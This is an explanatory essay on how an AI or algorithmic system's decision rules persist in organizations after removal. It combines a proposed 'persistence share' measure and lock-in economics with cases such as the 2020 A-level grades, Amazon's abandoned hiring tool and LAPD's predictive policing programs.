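# Organizational lock-in that keeps an AI system's behavior in place after its removal

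## What can remain when an AI system is switched off

Organizations use AI systems to score, rank and recommend, and eventually stop using most of them. A court may forbid the system, a contract may end, or a better product may come along. The organization may still keep the way of making decisions that it developed around the software.

A hypothetical benefits office uses a program for three years to give each application a fraud risk score, and caseworkers refuse most of the applications that score high. Nobody tells the caseworkers how the score works, but they see enough files to notice that applicants with more than two addresses in a year, or a gap of over six months between jobs, nearly always score high. When the office switches the program off, the caseworkers go back to judging files on their own, but they keep refusing people who exceed either cutoff.

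*Removal* means that an organization stops using an AI system, whether it shuts the system down, replaces it or returns to an earlier version. *Residual influence* is the difference between what the organization does after removal and what it would have done had it never used the system. In the benefits office, residual influence consists of the refusals that caseworkers issue today but would not have issued if the score had never existed.

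This problem is distinct from two similar ones. One is that a system can be hard to remove at all. Economists speak of *lock-in* when leaving a practice costs more than keeping it, even though a better one is available. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose skills erode while it relies on AI. In the model, a temporary rise in the benefit of AI can leave people dependent on it after the benefit has fallen back. Technical and bureaucratic dependencies also make systems hard to remove. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) found that organizations gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than algorithms on which other processes depended.

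An organization may also work worse once the system is gone. Suppose caseworkers who never had the program close 30 files a day, and caseworkers who have it close 45. If the office's staff drop from 45 to 30 after removal, they have lost a useful tool but are otherwise unchanged. If they drop to 24, the staff or the way they work has changed. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) stress that poorer performance without a tool is not, by itself, evidence that using the tool damaged anyone's competence.

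These problems can occur together or separately. The office in the invented example switched its program off without trouble, and its caseworkers may be closing files at a good pace. A manager who checked only those two things would conclude that the removal had gone well.

### The persistence share

A simple ratio expresses how much of a system's effect on decisions is still there after removal:

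persistence share = (after − never) / (during − never)

Here "during" is the approval rate with the system on, "after" is the rate once it is off, and "never" is the rate the office would have had if it had never adopted the system. Say the office would approve 70% of applications without the score, approved 50% with it, and approves 56% after removing it. The score lowered approvals by 20 percentage points. Removal brought back 6 of them, and 14 are still missing:

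(56 − 70) / (50 − 70) = −14 / −20 = 0.7

So 70% of the effect remained after the system was switched off. A share of 0 would mean that the office decides as if the score had never existed, and a share of 1 would mean that switching off the system changed nothing.

The two differences in the persistence share closely resemble two effects from the statistics of clinical trials. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines a "global effect", which compares people who have an algorithm's help on every decision with people who never have it. It also defines a "skilling effect", which compares people who had the help and then lost it with people who never had it. Dividing the skilling effect by the global effect gives a ratio of the same form as the persistence share. Wang and Baiocchi do not calculate this ratio, and they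 define both effects on outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, whereas the persistence share uses the decisions themselves.

A high persistence share is not always bad, because people may have learned something from the system if its advice was good. In a randomized experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants answered follow-up questions without the AI assistant that some had used for the main task. Part of the assistant's benefit carried over, and the experiment found no evidence that having used it did harm. Most employers would welcome this kind of residual influence, but the follow-up came straight after the task, so it measures a short-run effect and not a lasting skill.

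The term "never" in the formula cannot be observed directly because it is a *counterfactual*, a history that did not happen. The approval rate from before the office adopted the system is an imperfect substitute, because even without the score, staff would have gained experience over the three years, applicants would have changed, and the rules might have changed too. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues make the same objection to before-and-after comparisons in general, and argue that the right comparison is with another possible course of events over the same period.

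The error can be large. Suppose the legislature tightened the eligibility rules while the score was in use, and that under the new rules the office would now approve 60% if it had never had the score. The other two figures stay the same, and the 50% comes from the last months before removal, when the new rules already applied. The persistence share is then (56 − 60) / (50 − 60) = 0.4, compared with 0.7 under the old baseline of 70%. If the new rules alone would have brought approvals down to 56%, the share is 0, and the change in the law explains the whole drop from 70% to 56%. The "during" figure can become outdated in the same way, which is why Wang and Baiocchi define every term of their comparisons at the same point in time.

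A randomized trial can measure what remains after an algorithm is removed. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some decision-makers always have the algorithm, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt at all with how people's behavior changes with repeated use.

Their design also assumes that each person's decisions do not depend on whether colleagues have the algorithm. This assumption fits an individual physician better than an office, where it is often false because a caseworker who never saw a score can learn the system's cutoffs from a colleague. The "never" group then drifts toward the system's behavior, and the trial understates how much of that behavior persists. Randomizing whole offices would mostly solve this, but it would require many offices. An organization that ran no trial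 before it removed a system has to use sister offices that never adopted it as a comparison, or the pre-adoption rate with some adjustment.

The share can be less than 0 or greater than 1. If the office approved 74% after removal, the share would be (74 − 70) / (50 − 70) = −0.2. A negative value means that the organization has moved in the opposite direction from the system's effect, perhaps because staff embarrassed by the score have become more lenient. If the office approved only 46%, the share would be 1.2, meaning that the effect was stronger after removal than while the system was in use. This could happen if the program weighed a gap in employment against other facts in the file, but caseworkers remember only the gap and treat it as grounds for refusal.

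The ratio has two weaknesses. First, it is erratic when the system had little effect. If the score had moved approvals from 70% to 69%, an "after" rate of 67% would yield a share of 3, which mostly reflects noise. Second, an overall rate can hide changes for particular groups. A score that shifted approvals from one group of applicants to another might leave the overall rate at 70% throughout. The denominator is then zero and the share is undefined, even if caseworkers go on favoring the same group for years. Calculating the share for each group avoids this, provided that someone knows which groups to examine.

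### From "algorithmic imprint" to "AI debris"

Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) gave the first well-known name to what remains after an algorithm is removed in *The Algorithmic Imprint*. They compare it to a footprint left in the sand, and call the period after an organization stops using an algorithm its "afterlife". They studied the algorithm that standardized A-level exam grades in 2020, which the exam boards withdrew after protests, and concluded that there is "no simple 'undo' button for algorithmic deployments".

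Ehsan and colleagues find imprints at three levels. At the infrastructural level, people keep using data and practices that the algorithm required. At the social level, relationships between people have changed. At the individual level, people are left with an impression of what the algorithm did to them, sometimes with real distress. The concept is much wider than residual influence, since an imprint starts to form while the system is still running and includes a student's sense of injustice as well as a grade that the algorithm helped to shape. That breadth suits a study of harm, but it means that finding an imprint does not establish that anyone still decides as the algorithm did.

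Johnson and colleagues then applied the concept in a broader study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which had ended with the algorithm being abandoned. They use the imprint to describe the last phase of the process, which they call "death". They found that in most cases where an organization dropped an algorithm after deploying it, the organization did not reconsider the decisions it had already made with it.

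Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) covers much of the same ground as Ehsan and colleagues, but from the perspective of corporate and public governance. It does not cite them, so the two concepts appear to have been developed independently. Frimpong defines AI debris as the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that continue to influence decisions, legitimacy and organizational capability after its active use ends. He distinguishes it from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make software still in use costly to maintain. Engineers can fix technical debt by rewriting the software, but an organization left with debris no longer has any software to rewrite.

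Frimpong sorts debris into six types and gives each a question that an auditor could in principle answer from evidence. The last column shows which types keep the system's behavior going. Frimpong does not ask this, but the six types divide fairly cleanly between those that do and those that don't.

| Type of debris | Frimpong's identifying question, paraphrased | Does it preserve the system's behavior? |
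| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Yes |
| Data | Do current records still contain classifications that the system produced? | Yes, if anyone decides on the basis of those records |
| Capability | Could staff do the pre-AI task competently today, without the system? | Indirectly, by making the older way of working unavailable |
| Equity | Do specific people still bear unresolved harm from the system's past decisions? | No |
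| Legitimacy | Do outsiders remain skeptical of the institution, whether or not the system affected them personally? | No |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for remediation today? | No |

The bottom three rows describe lasting harm, or a failure to deal with it. A family that lost its home after a wrongful refusal is still worse off even if every new decision is sound. That harm doesn't reproduce the system's choices, and neither does public distrust or a vacant post, though a vacant post may mean that nobody looks for the things that do. One category can also lead to another. If a caseworker reads an old refusal in the file and counts it against a new application, the harm has become data debris as well. Frimpong allows for such overlaps by having the auditor assign each observation a primary type and note the others.

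Capability debris is the least clear case, because staff who have lost a skill will not necessarily make the system's mistakes. They may make new mistakes or rely on whatever checklist the system left behind, and only the checklist preserves the system's behavior.

The invented benefits office exposes a gap in Frimpong's questions. Its written workflow no longer refers to the score, its records may be clean, and its caseworkers can process an application competently by any ordinary test, but they still refuse people at the score's cutoffs. Frimpong recognizes the mechanism, writing that institutional memory can preserve a system's categories and thresholds as informal "best practices". But an auditor who put his questions literally could pass this office on all three types that matter for behavior. To find the cutoffs, the auditor would have to compare actual decisions, as the persistence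 share requires.

### Amazon's hiring tool

Frimpong illustrates procedural, capability and equity debris with a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The facts come from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon's engineers had been working since 2014 on software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. They built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of resumes, mostly from men. The models marked down resumes that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon removed these penalties but had no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

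Frimpong suggests that recruiters who had seen such ratings for years may have absorbed some of the pattern, but he says that any claim of lasting influence on Amazon's hiring is an inference from mechanisms "rather than documented evidence". No independently verified account describes what happened to Amazon's screening habits after the tool was gone. He considers this lack of evidence informative, since the public record covers the bias in detail but contains almost nothing about its organizational consequences. The lack of evidence is equally consistent with there having been no consequences.

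The effect may also have been small. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Frimpong leaves this denial out. If Amazon's statement is right, hiring while the tool was in use was about the same as it would have been without the tool, and there was no effect to persist. The sources also said that by the end the tool returned results almost at random, which would have given recruiters little to learn from.

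Frimpong's other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, was the subject of a parliamentary inquiry and is far better documented. But he uses it to show equity, legitimacy and accountability debris, the types that consist of lasting harm. His only example of the types that would keep a system's behavior in place is the case he concedes is inferred.

Some of Amazon's project is known to have survived. One of Dastin's sources said that a "much-watered down version" of the software was still used for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. An undated Amazon page about its hiring methods says that for some roles machine learning now moves certain applicants forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their resumes, and that all other applicants go to a recruiter. This shows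 that the company returned to automated screening, but it is not evidence that the new tools or the recruiters inherited anything from the old software.

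## Why organizations do not return to their earlier state

When a company drops one piece of screening software and later adopts another, as Amazon did, the reason may be that returning to its earlier way of working can cost more than replacing the software. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in markets where several technologies compete. Their central concept is *increasing returns*: a technology becomes more useful to each new user as more people adopt it.

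### How an early lead settles the outcome

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Each customer takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of the customers (type R) have a natural preference for A, and the other half (type S) have a natural preference for B. But the payoffs also rise with the number of earlier adopters, n_A and n_B:

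| Customer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

An S customer, who otherwise prefers B, chooses A once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. R customers switch to B under the mirror-image condition.

Suppose that customers of both types get 10 from the technology they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier adopter. A lead of three then outweighs anyone's preference, because 3 × 2 is more than the gap of 5. One possible run goes like this:

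| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | S | 15 | 12 | A | 6 | 1 |

The sixth customer naturally prefers B but takes A, and so does everyone who comes later, because each adoption widens A's lead. If the same seven people had arrived with the three S customers first, B would have led by three before any R customer appeared, and all seven would have chosen B. This is called *path dependence*, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of past choices as well as on what people want and what the technologies can do.

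With these numbers, each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If the first customer chooses A, A's chance rises to two thirds, and a lead of two raises it to five sixths. The market settles after nine customers on average.

A subsidy can still change the result, but it has to come early. A payment of just over 1 would have won the sixth customer for B. Once A leads by 100, winning a single S customer takes a payment of more than 195. Lock-in also requires returns that keep rising with adoption. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people use it, customers turn to whichever one is behind, and the two share the market.

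Customers in Arthur's model never switch technologies, so it explains why newcomers choose what others already use better than it explains why existing users cannot leave. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, Arthur (1983) conceded that the most common real case fits none of his formal models. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when the conditions change, users and the surrounding equipment have already adapted to the technology. One of his examples is the programming language FORTRAN. A benefits office that has arranged its work around a risk score is in much the same position.

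### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous example of this kind of adaptation is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to the 1870s, when Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming. By the 1890s other designs had solved the jamming problem, some of them with a more sensible keyboard, but the industry still settled on QWERTY.

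David gives three reasons why one typewriter layout became locked in. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its layout (technical interrelatedness). The whole system of machines, typists and typing schools became cheaper per user as one layout spread (economies of scale). And typists who had learned to touch-type on one layout could not easily switch to another (quasi-irreversibility of investment). Changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers of rival typewriters adopted the layout typists already knew.

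David also argued that the market had chosen the wrong layout. He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. If they are right, QWERTY's survival is easy to explain, because typists had little reason to switch.

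They followed this with a more general argument. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which make increasingly strong claims:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, but it was a good choice. The benefits office knew that its risk score would be expensive to give up, and the score was worth it anyway.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. The score has a defect that no test could have revealed before the purchase.
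- **Third degree.** People knew of a better option and could feasibly have taken it, but they did not. The office bought the score despite a test that showed the defect, or it stays with the score today although leaving would be worth the cost.

Only the third degree implies an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. Where a better path exists and people know about it, somebody can usually profit by organizing the switch. For instance, the owner of the better technology can subsidize its first users and recover the money from later ones. Their main example is the videotape market, where an early lead did not decide the outcome. Sony's Betamax had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS offered longer recording times and was outselling Betamax within months of launching there.

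Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), an article on the history website Jane Takes On History, reports experiments from 2009 in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

This seriously weakens the claim that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. It does much less to weaken the idea that leaving a technology can be expensive, which Liebowitz and Margolis accept. They point out that a firm will rationally keep an inferior technology as long as its running costs are below the full costs of the new one, including its purchase. They count this as harmless, first-degree path dependence. The two sides disagree about whether staying is a mistake, but an organization can have good reasons of its own to keep a defective AI system.

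Their optimism is also justified only if the people who would gain from a change can pay for it. Typewriter buyers could, in principle. A family that loses its benefits because of a faulty risk score can't offer the office money to replace the system. So the argument that profit will correct bad choices is much weaker when a system harms people who are not its customers.

### From markets to single organizations

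Unlike a market, an organization has managers who can order everyone to change at once. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, ask why such orders often fail. Their theory has three phases. In the *preformation* phase, an organization can choose among many actions, though its history and culture already limit it somewhat. One of its decisions then happens to start a self-reinforcing process. During the *formation* phase, this process makes one way of working more and more attractive and harder to reverse. In the *lock-in* phase, that way of working is fixed, apart from minor variations.

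They name four mechanisms that can drive the process. The examples from the benefits office are invented.

- **Coordination effects.** A shared rule saves more effort as more people follow it. If every caseworker sorts files by risk score, anyone can take over a colleague's files without a long explanation.
- **Complementarity effects.** Practices that fit together are worth more than the same practices apart. The office sets its staffing, its appeals procedure and its fraud investigations to match the score, and changing one of them would then disrupt the others.
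- **Learning effects.** People get faster and make fewer errors at what they do repeatedly. Caseworkers become good at handling scored files, while their skill at judging unscored ones may decay.
- **Adaptive expectation effects.** People adopt a practice because they expect others to adopt it. A supervisor who ignores the score risks looking careless if every other supervisor uses it.

These mechanisms call for different remedies. When coordination holds a practice in place, people may be willing to switch once they are confident that their colleagues will too, and a credible order can give them that confidence. Learning is harder to reverse because experience with one way of working does not transfer easily to another. If a manager abolishes the risk score, the staff will still lack practice at working without it. Sydow and colleagues suggest that in such cases the alternative may need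 a costly subsidy until it catches up.

Sydow and colleagues apply the term *path dependence* only where a self-reinforcing mechanism is at work, so spending a lot on a system is not enough to qualify. Money already spent is a *sunk cost*, which a rational manager ignores because no decision can recover it. An office that bought an expensive program and never changed its procedures to fit it might be reluctant to drop the program, but could do so without much trouble.

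The evidence for the theory is mostly case histories, such as those of newspapers that kept their print routines while online competitors grew. Researchers usually choose these cases because they already know the organization failed to adapt, so the cases illustrate the mechanisms but don't show how common those mechanisms are. The 2009 article also repeats David's view that QWERTY is an inferior standard, but the theory does not depend on it.

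In a later restatement, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) distinguish the loss of flexibility from a "rationality shift", the point at which changed circumstances make a once useful practice harmful. The two can happen years apart. An office may become unable to work without its AI system while the system is still doing well, and find out only when it wants to stop using it.

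### A defect worth leaving for, until it isn't

Suppose an office discovers a defect in its AI system. After accounting for everything the system saves, keeping it would cost 60 a year more than manual work, or 300 over the five years the office plans for. To return to manual work, the office would have to hire and retrain staff, rewrite its procedures and reconnect its records. This would cost 50 after one year of using the system and 400 after five.

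| Defect discovered after | Cost of staying | Cost of returning to manual work | Gain from returning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year of use | 300 | 50 | 250 |
| Five years of use | 300 | 400 | −100 |

The defect is the same in both rows, but it justifies leaving only in the first. If the cost of returning rises by an equal amount each year, leaving stops saving money after a little less than four years of use. After one year, the office should leave over any defect that costs more than 10 a year, but after five years, only over one that costs more than 80 a year.

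The calculation ignores interest. Including it would strengthen the case for staying, because the office pays to leave now and benefits later. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states the general rule that staying is the stable choice unless the discounted gain from the new technology exceeds the cost of switching. The rise from 50 to 400 is also an assumption. Learning curves flatten, so the cost of leaving might rise quickly at first and then level off. A system that few other processes depend on might never become expensive to remove, which fits what Johnson and colleagues found when they compared chatbots with more deeply embedded algorithms.

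The office's incentive to leave also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose that applicants whom the office wrongly refuses bear 50 of the 60 lost each year, and the office bears only 10. Over five years the office loses 50 by staying, which equals the cost of leaving after one year. It therefore has no financial reason to leave even that early, although leaving would save the office and the applicants 250 in total. Liebowitz and Margolis would have to count this as an avoidable error if the applicants had a feasible way to bring about the change, but the applicants probably have none.

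### What a forced removal leaves open

Suppose a court orders the office to stop using the system. The order does not lower the cost of going back to the office's old manual process. The office could also comply by writing down the system's rules and having caseworkers apply them by hand, or by buying a similar system from another supplier.

To continue with invented figures, say that a checklist of the old rules costs 20 to write and brings the same loss of 60 a year as the software did. A similar system costs 150 to buy and install, and its defect is half as bad, so it loses 30 a year. Restoring the old process costs 50 or 400, as before, and removes the loss altogether. Over five years the office faces these totals:

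| Option | After one year of use | After five years of use | After five years, if the office bears only a sixth of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore the old process | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Apply the old rules by hand | 320 | 320 | 70 |
| Buy a similar system | 300 | 300 | 175 |

After a short period of use, restoring the old process is the cheapest option because the experienced staff are still there, the old forms still exist, and few other departments rely on the score. After five years, buying a similar system is cheapest by a small margin. But if applicants bear most of the loss, the checklist is by far the cheapest option for the office, even though it repeats all the old errors.

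Applying the rules by hand is attractive when the rules are simple and caseworkers already know them, as with the two cutoffs in the first example of the benefits office. It requires no purchase and little training, and the rest of the office can carry on as if the score still existed. But the staff time it takes grows with the number of applications. And if the program combined hundreds of facts about each applicant, caseworkers couldn't reproduce its calculation and would have to use a rough version.

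For an office with many files and few staff, the most sensible replacement for a removed AI system is a similar one. The replacement costs less if the office has kept the data feeds and procedures that the old system needed. Suppliers therefore have a reason to fit their products to those feeds and procedures, much as typewriter makers in the 1890s fitted their machines to people who already knew QWERTY. A new product that gives scores on the old scale saves the customer a lot of reorganization. It will not necessarily have the old system's defect, but it can be convenient for the customer and sell well even if it does.

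The court's order removes the same software in all three cases, but the effects on applicants are very different. If the office fully restores the process it used before the software, the persistence share should fall to around 0. If caseworkers apply the software's rules exactly, the share stays at 1. If the office adopts a replacement system, the share could be almost anything, depending on how closely the new system's decisions resemble the old one's. An order that bans only the software leaves this choice to the office, and the longer the software has been in use, the less likely the office is to restore the earlier process, because of the cost. To change the decisions, a court would have to ban the rules as well as the software, or ensure that someone pays for the return to manual work.

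## Routines and procedures built around the system's outputs

A court that wanted to ban an AI system's rules along with its software would first have to find those rules. They might be in a manual, a form, the standing agenda of a weekly meeting, or the advice experienced staff give new colleagues. Much of this is *routine*, which in the study of organizations means a repeated, recognizable pattern of action that several people carry out.

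### How a routine stores a rule

Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, distinguish two aspects of a routine. The *ostensive* aspect is people's general idea of how their office handles an application. The *performative* aspect is what particular people do with a particular file on a particular day. Caseworkers form the general idea by handling many files, and they rely on it to decide what to do next.

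Feldman and Pentland argue that routines, which researchers had traditionally treated as a cause of inertia, are also a source of change. People never perform a routine exactly the same way twice, and a variation they repeat often enough becomes part of the general idea of the routine.

Forms, checklists and software support a routine, and later work in the field gives these *artifacts* a larger role. An artifact does not fully determine what people do. A form can require a caseworker to enter a risk band, but the caseworker may decide the case first and fill in the band afterward.

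A rule can exist in people's idea of the job, in their daily practice and in their paperwork. If a manager removes the risk band from the form, caseworkers who have sorted files by band for three years can go on doing so from memory. If the form stays but those caseworkers leave, their replacements can learn the bands from it. The theory explains how a rule could survive the loss of the software or fade while the software is still running, but it does not predict which will happen.

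### One output in four places

Suppose the program in the invented benefits office also sorted applications into low, medium and high risk, and rated 30 of the 200 it received each week high risk. Over three years, the office could build the high-risk category into its work in several ways.

An office may record the band an AI system assigns to each applicant in a field on the case form, and its filing software will not close a case until someone fills in that field. After the system is removed, caseworkers still have to enter something, so they choose a band themselves. Each band stays in use, though different applicants may end up in it. Staff can also rebuild such a form on their own initiative, as accountants did when they copied a discontinued program's form into a spreadsheet.

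Managers then meet every Monday to go through the files in the high-risk band. Once the program is gone, nobody has a list for the meeting, and the easiest solution is to ask a caseworker to draw one up.

The number of files the program flags also determines staffing. Because the program flagged 30 files a week, the office hired three fraud investigators, who can each handle ten. After the program is removed, a supervisor who wants to keep them busy still needs 30 referrals a week. If the office would have referred only 12 a week had it never used the program, the persistence share for the number of referrals is (30 − 12) / (30 − 12) = 1. But the 30 applicants might be entirely different from the ones the program would have picked.

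The caseworkers' informal rule of refusing people at the score's two cutoffs preserves the program's choice of whom to refuse, and can do so even if the total number of refusals changes.

An auditor who counts referrals would find the staffing effect but could miss the informal rule. The remedies also differ, since the office can change a form in an afternoon but has to find other work for the investigators, and it can't repeal the informal rule because it never wrote the rule down.

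### The 2020 A-level grades

The A-level grades that Ehsan and colleagues studied are a case in which people reshaped their own work to supply an algorithm with data. A-levels are British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries, and universities rely on them heavily for admission. When the pandemic led the exam boards to cancel the June 2020 exams, the boards replaced them with grades based on three elements:

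- an estimated grade from the teacher in each subject, based on earlier work
- a ranking of the students in each subject, from best to worst, with no ties
- a statistical standardization, which adjusted the results using the school's past performance

Ehsan and colleagues reconstructed what followed in Bangladesh from interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers. The first element was unreliable from the start, because students do most of their studying in the last month or two before an exam and only a minority of the schools had kept rigorous records of earlier work. To fill the gap, some teachers set online mock exams from old question papers, and many students copied the answers from the published marking guides.

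The boards did not explain why teachers could not rank two students as equal. They released the first details of the standardization around July 31, six weeks after the teachers' deadline. According to Ehsan and colleagues, the boards prohibited ties only because the algorithm needed rankings without them.

The boards published the standardized grades on August 11, and students protested around the world. On August 17 the Cambridge board withdrew the grades and promised that nobody would receive less than their teacher's estimate. All 33 students in the study kept their grades or received better ones.

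The boards used the estimates that teachers had submitted in June, when the teachers were also preparing rankings for the algorithm, and did not ask them to grade anyone again. One teacher told the researchers that "the ghost of the algorithm is still there". Every teacher in the study reported that they would have assigned certain grades differently without the ban on ties.

Teachers in Bangladesh customarily mark mock exams harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed that the algorithm would raise the grades to compensate. They may have carried this harshness into their estimates, expecting a correction that the algorithm did not make. Ehsan and colleagues report the mistaken assumption but do not examine whether it affected the final grades.

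Suppose the last step, standardization, lowered a school's average by 8 points, and the teachers' adjustments to suit the algorithm had already lowered it by 2. Withdrawing only the standardization restores 8 of the 10 lost points, so the persistence share is 2 / 10 = 0.2.

Nobody knows the real figures, because there are no regraded results to compare with the originals. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Teachers can rank students without changing any grades, since two students can both get a B and still rank fourth and fifth. The teachers were also recalling their decisions a year or more later. In the second round of interviews, the researchers introduced the idea of an imprint and asked directly whether the ranking had changed the teachers' grading. Teachers whose students had blamed them for the results had some reason to say yes.

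The case is also narrower than the general claim Ehsan and colleagues base on it, that such practices persist well beyond an algorithm's deployment. The boards used a formula without sophisticated machine learning, as the researchers acknowledge, and used it for one round of exams. The interviews support the view that the algorithm's requirements influenced one set of grades after its withdrawal, but they don't show that teachers kept ranking students without ties in later years. Asking the teachers for new estimates would have removed most of the problem with those grades, though the boards might still have owed students something for the first results.

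### Los Angeles after LASER and PredPol

The Los Angeles Police Department used two data-driven programs for much longer. The fullest account is the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General.

PredPol was commercial software that analyzed ten years of crime records and marked small boxes on a map where it predicted vehicle thefts and break-ins over the next 12 hours. Between calls, officers went on "missions" to these boxes to be seen there.

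Operation LASER, which the department began using in 2011, targeted both places and people. Analysts drew zones around clusters of gun crime on a heat map, and the department recorded how many hours officers spent in each zone, a figure it called "dosage". Analysts also gave people points for factors such as gang membership, gun arrests and recent contacts with the police. Each of the city's police districts was supposed to keep a list of at least 12 "Chronic Offenders" with the highest totals. Officers received bulletins about these people at roll call and reported every two weeks on what they had done about each person.

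The department stopped using the offender list in August 2018. In April 2019, Chief Michel Moore told the Police Commission that he would scrap the offender program after criticism from the inspector general and privacy groups (Police Magazine, 2019). The department dropped PredPol in 2020. Moore cited the cost, while campaigners credited their own protests, according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* dates the announcement of a new program to the month the department dropped PredPol.

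*Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021) is an official guide to the new program. Comparing it with the inspector general's description of the old programs shows fairly clearly what continued.

| Practice | Under LASER and PredPol | Under the program that followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing places | Zones around clusters of gun crime, and PredPol's boxes | "Neighborhood Engagement Areas" where crime has risen over the past year, and short street segments with a lot of crime |
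| Data for predicting or mapping crime | For PredPol, the type, place, date and time of past crimes | Mainly the type, place, date and time of past crimes |
| Officers' time | "Dosage", measured mostly by vehicle locators | Location tracking, which lets supervisors check that officers spend enough time in "focus areas" |
| Choosing people | Lists of at least 12 per Area, based on points | People on parole, probation or similar supervision, without LASER's points |
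| Instructions to officers | Bulletins on listed people, and missions to marked places | "Mission packets" for hot spots, with details of wanted people and stolen vehicles |
| Coordination | An operations center serving four high-crime Areas | An operations center in each of the city's four bureaus, with a daily conference call |

The last row is the strongest evidence of a direct link. The Office of the Inspector General found that when an Area was about to adopt LASER, staff from the South Bureau's operations center came to train its personnel. The department later treated that center as a model for the rest of the city. The agenda for its daily call includes crime trends, street segments and where to send officers. The department also sets weekly crime targets for Areas by dividing annual targets by 52, and an Area that exceeds one must explain in writing how it will respond.

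Hackman and colleagues trace the new approach to a program that began in 2009 with funding from the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance. The agency also funded LASER's research phase, which began the same year.

Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* concluded that the department's replacement plans largely shared the old programs' flaws. Bhuiyan (2021), in the Guardian's *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, reached much the same conclusion. The department, however, presents the new program as a change of purpose. Its guide acknowledges that policing focused only on suppressing crime often leaves neighborhoods "feeling over-policed, singled out, and unnerved". The guide makes public trust a goal alongside crime reduction and argues that police are less intrusive when they concentrate on very small areas.

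The rules about people changed much more than the rules about places. Limiting checks to people under supervision follows one of the inspector general's suggestions, and the department also planned to drop the requirement to keep a set number of names on a list. An Area that must always have 12 names will find 12 people even in a quiet year, which is the same problem as with the 30 referrals in the benefits office. The reasons for the two removals may explain why the rules about places changed less. The department dropped the offender list in response to specific criticism of how it worked, so it had to rewrite the rules. Its official reason for dropping PredPol was to save money, which gave it no reason to reconsider sending officers to boxes on a map.

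Not all of this continuity should be counted as residual influence, however. The department had been using Compstat, a system of crime statistics and meetings at which commanders answer for them, since 2003. It might well have built operations centers, mapped hot spots and tracked its cars without ever using LASER or PredPol. A better test would compare Los Angeles with similar departments that never used such programs. Johnson and colleagues note that dozens of American police departments used PredPol and that only some of them abandoned it, so researchers could also compare departments that quit with those that stayed.

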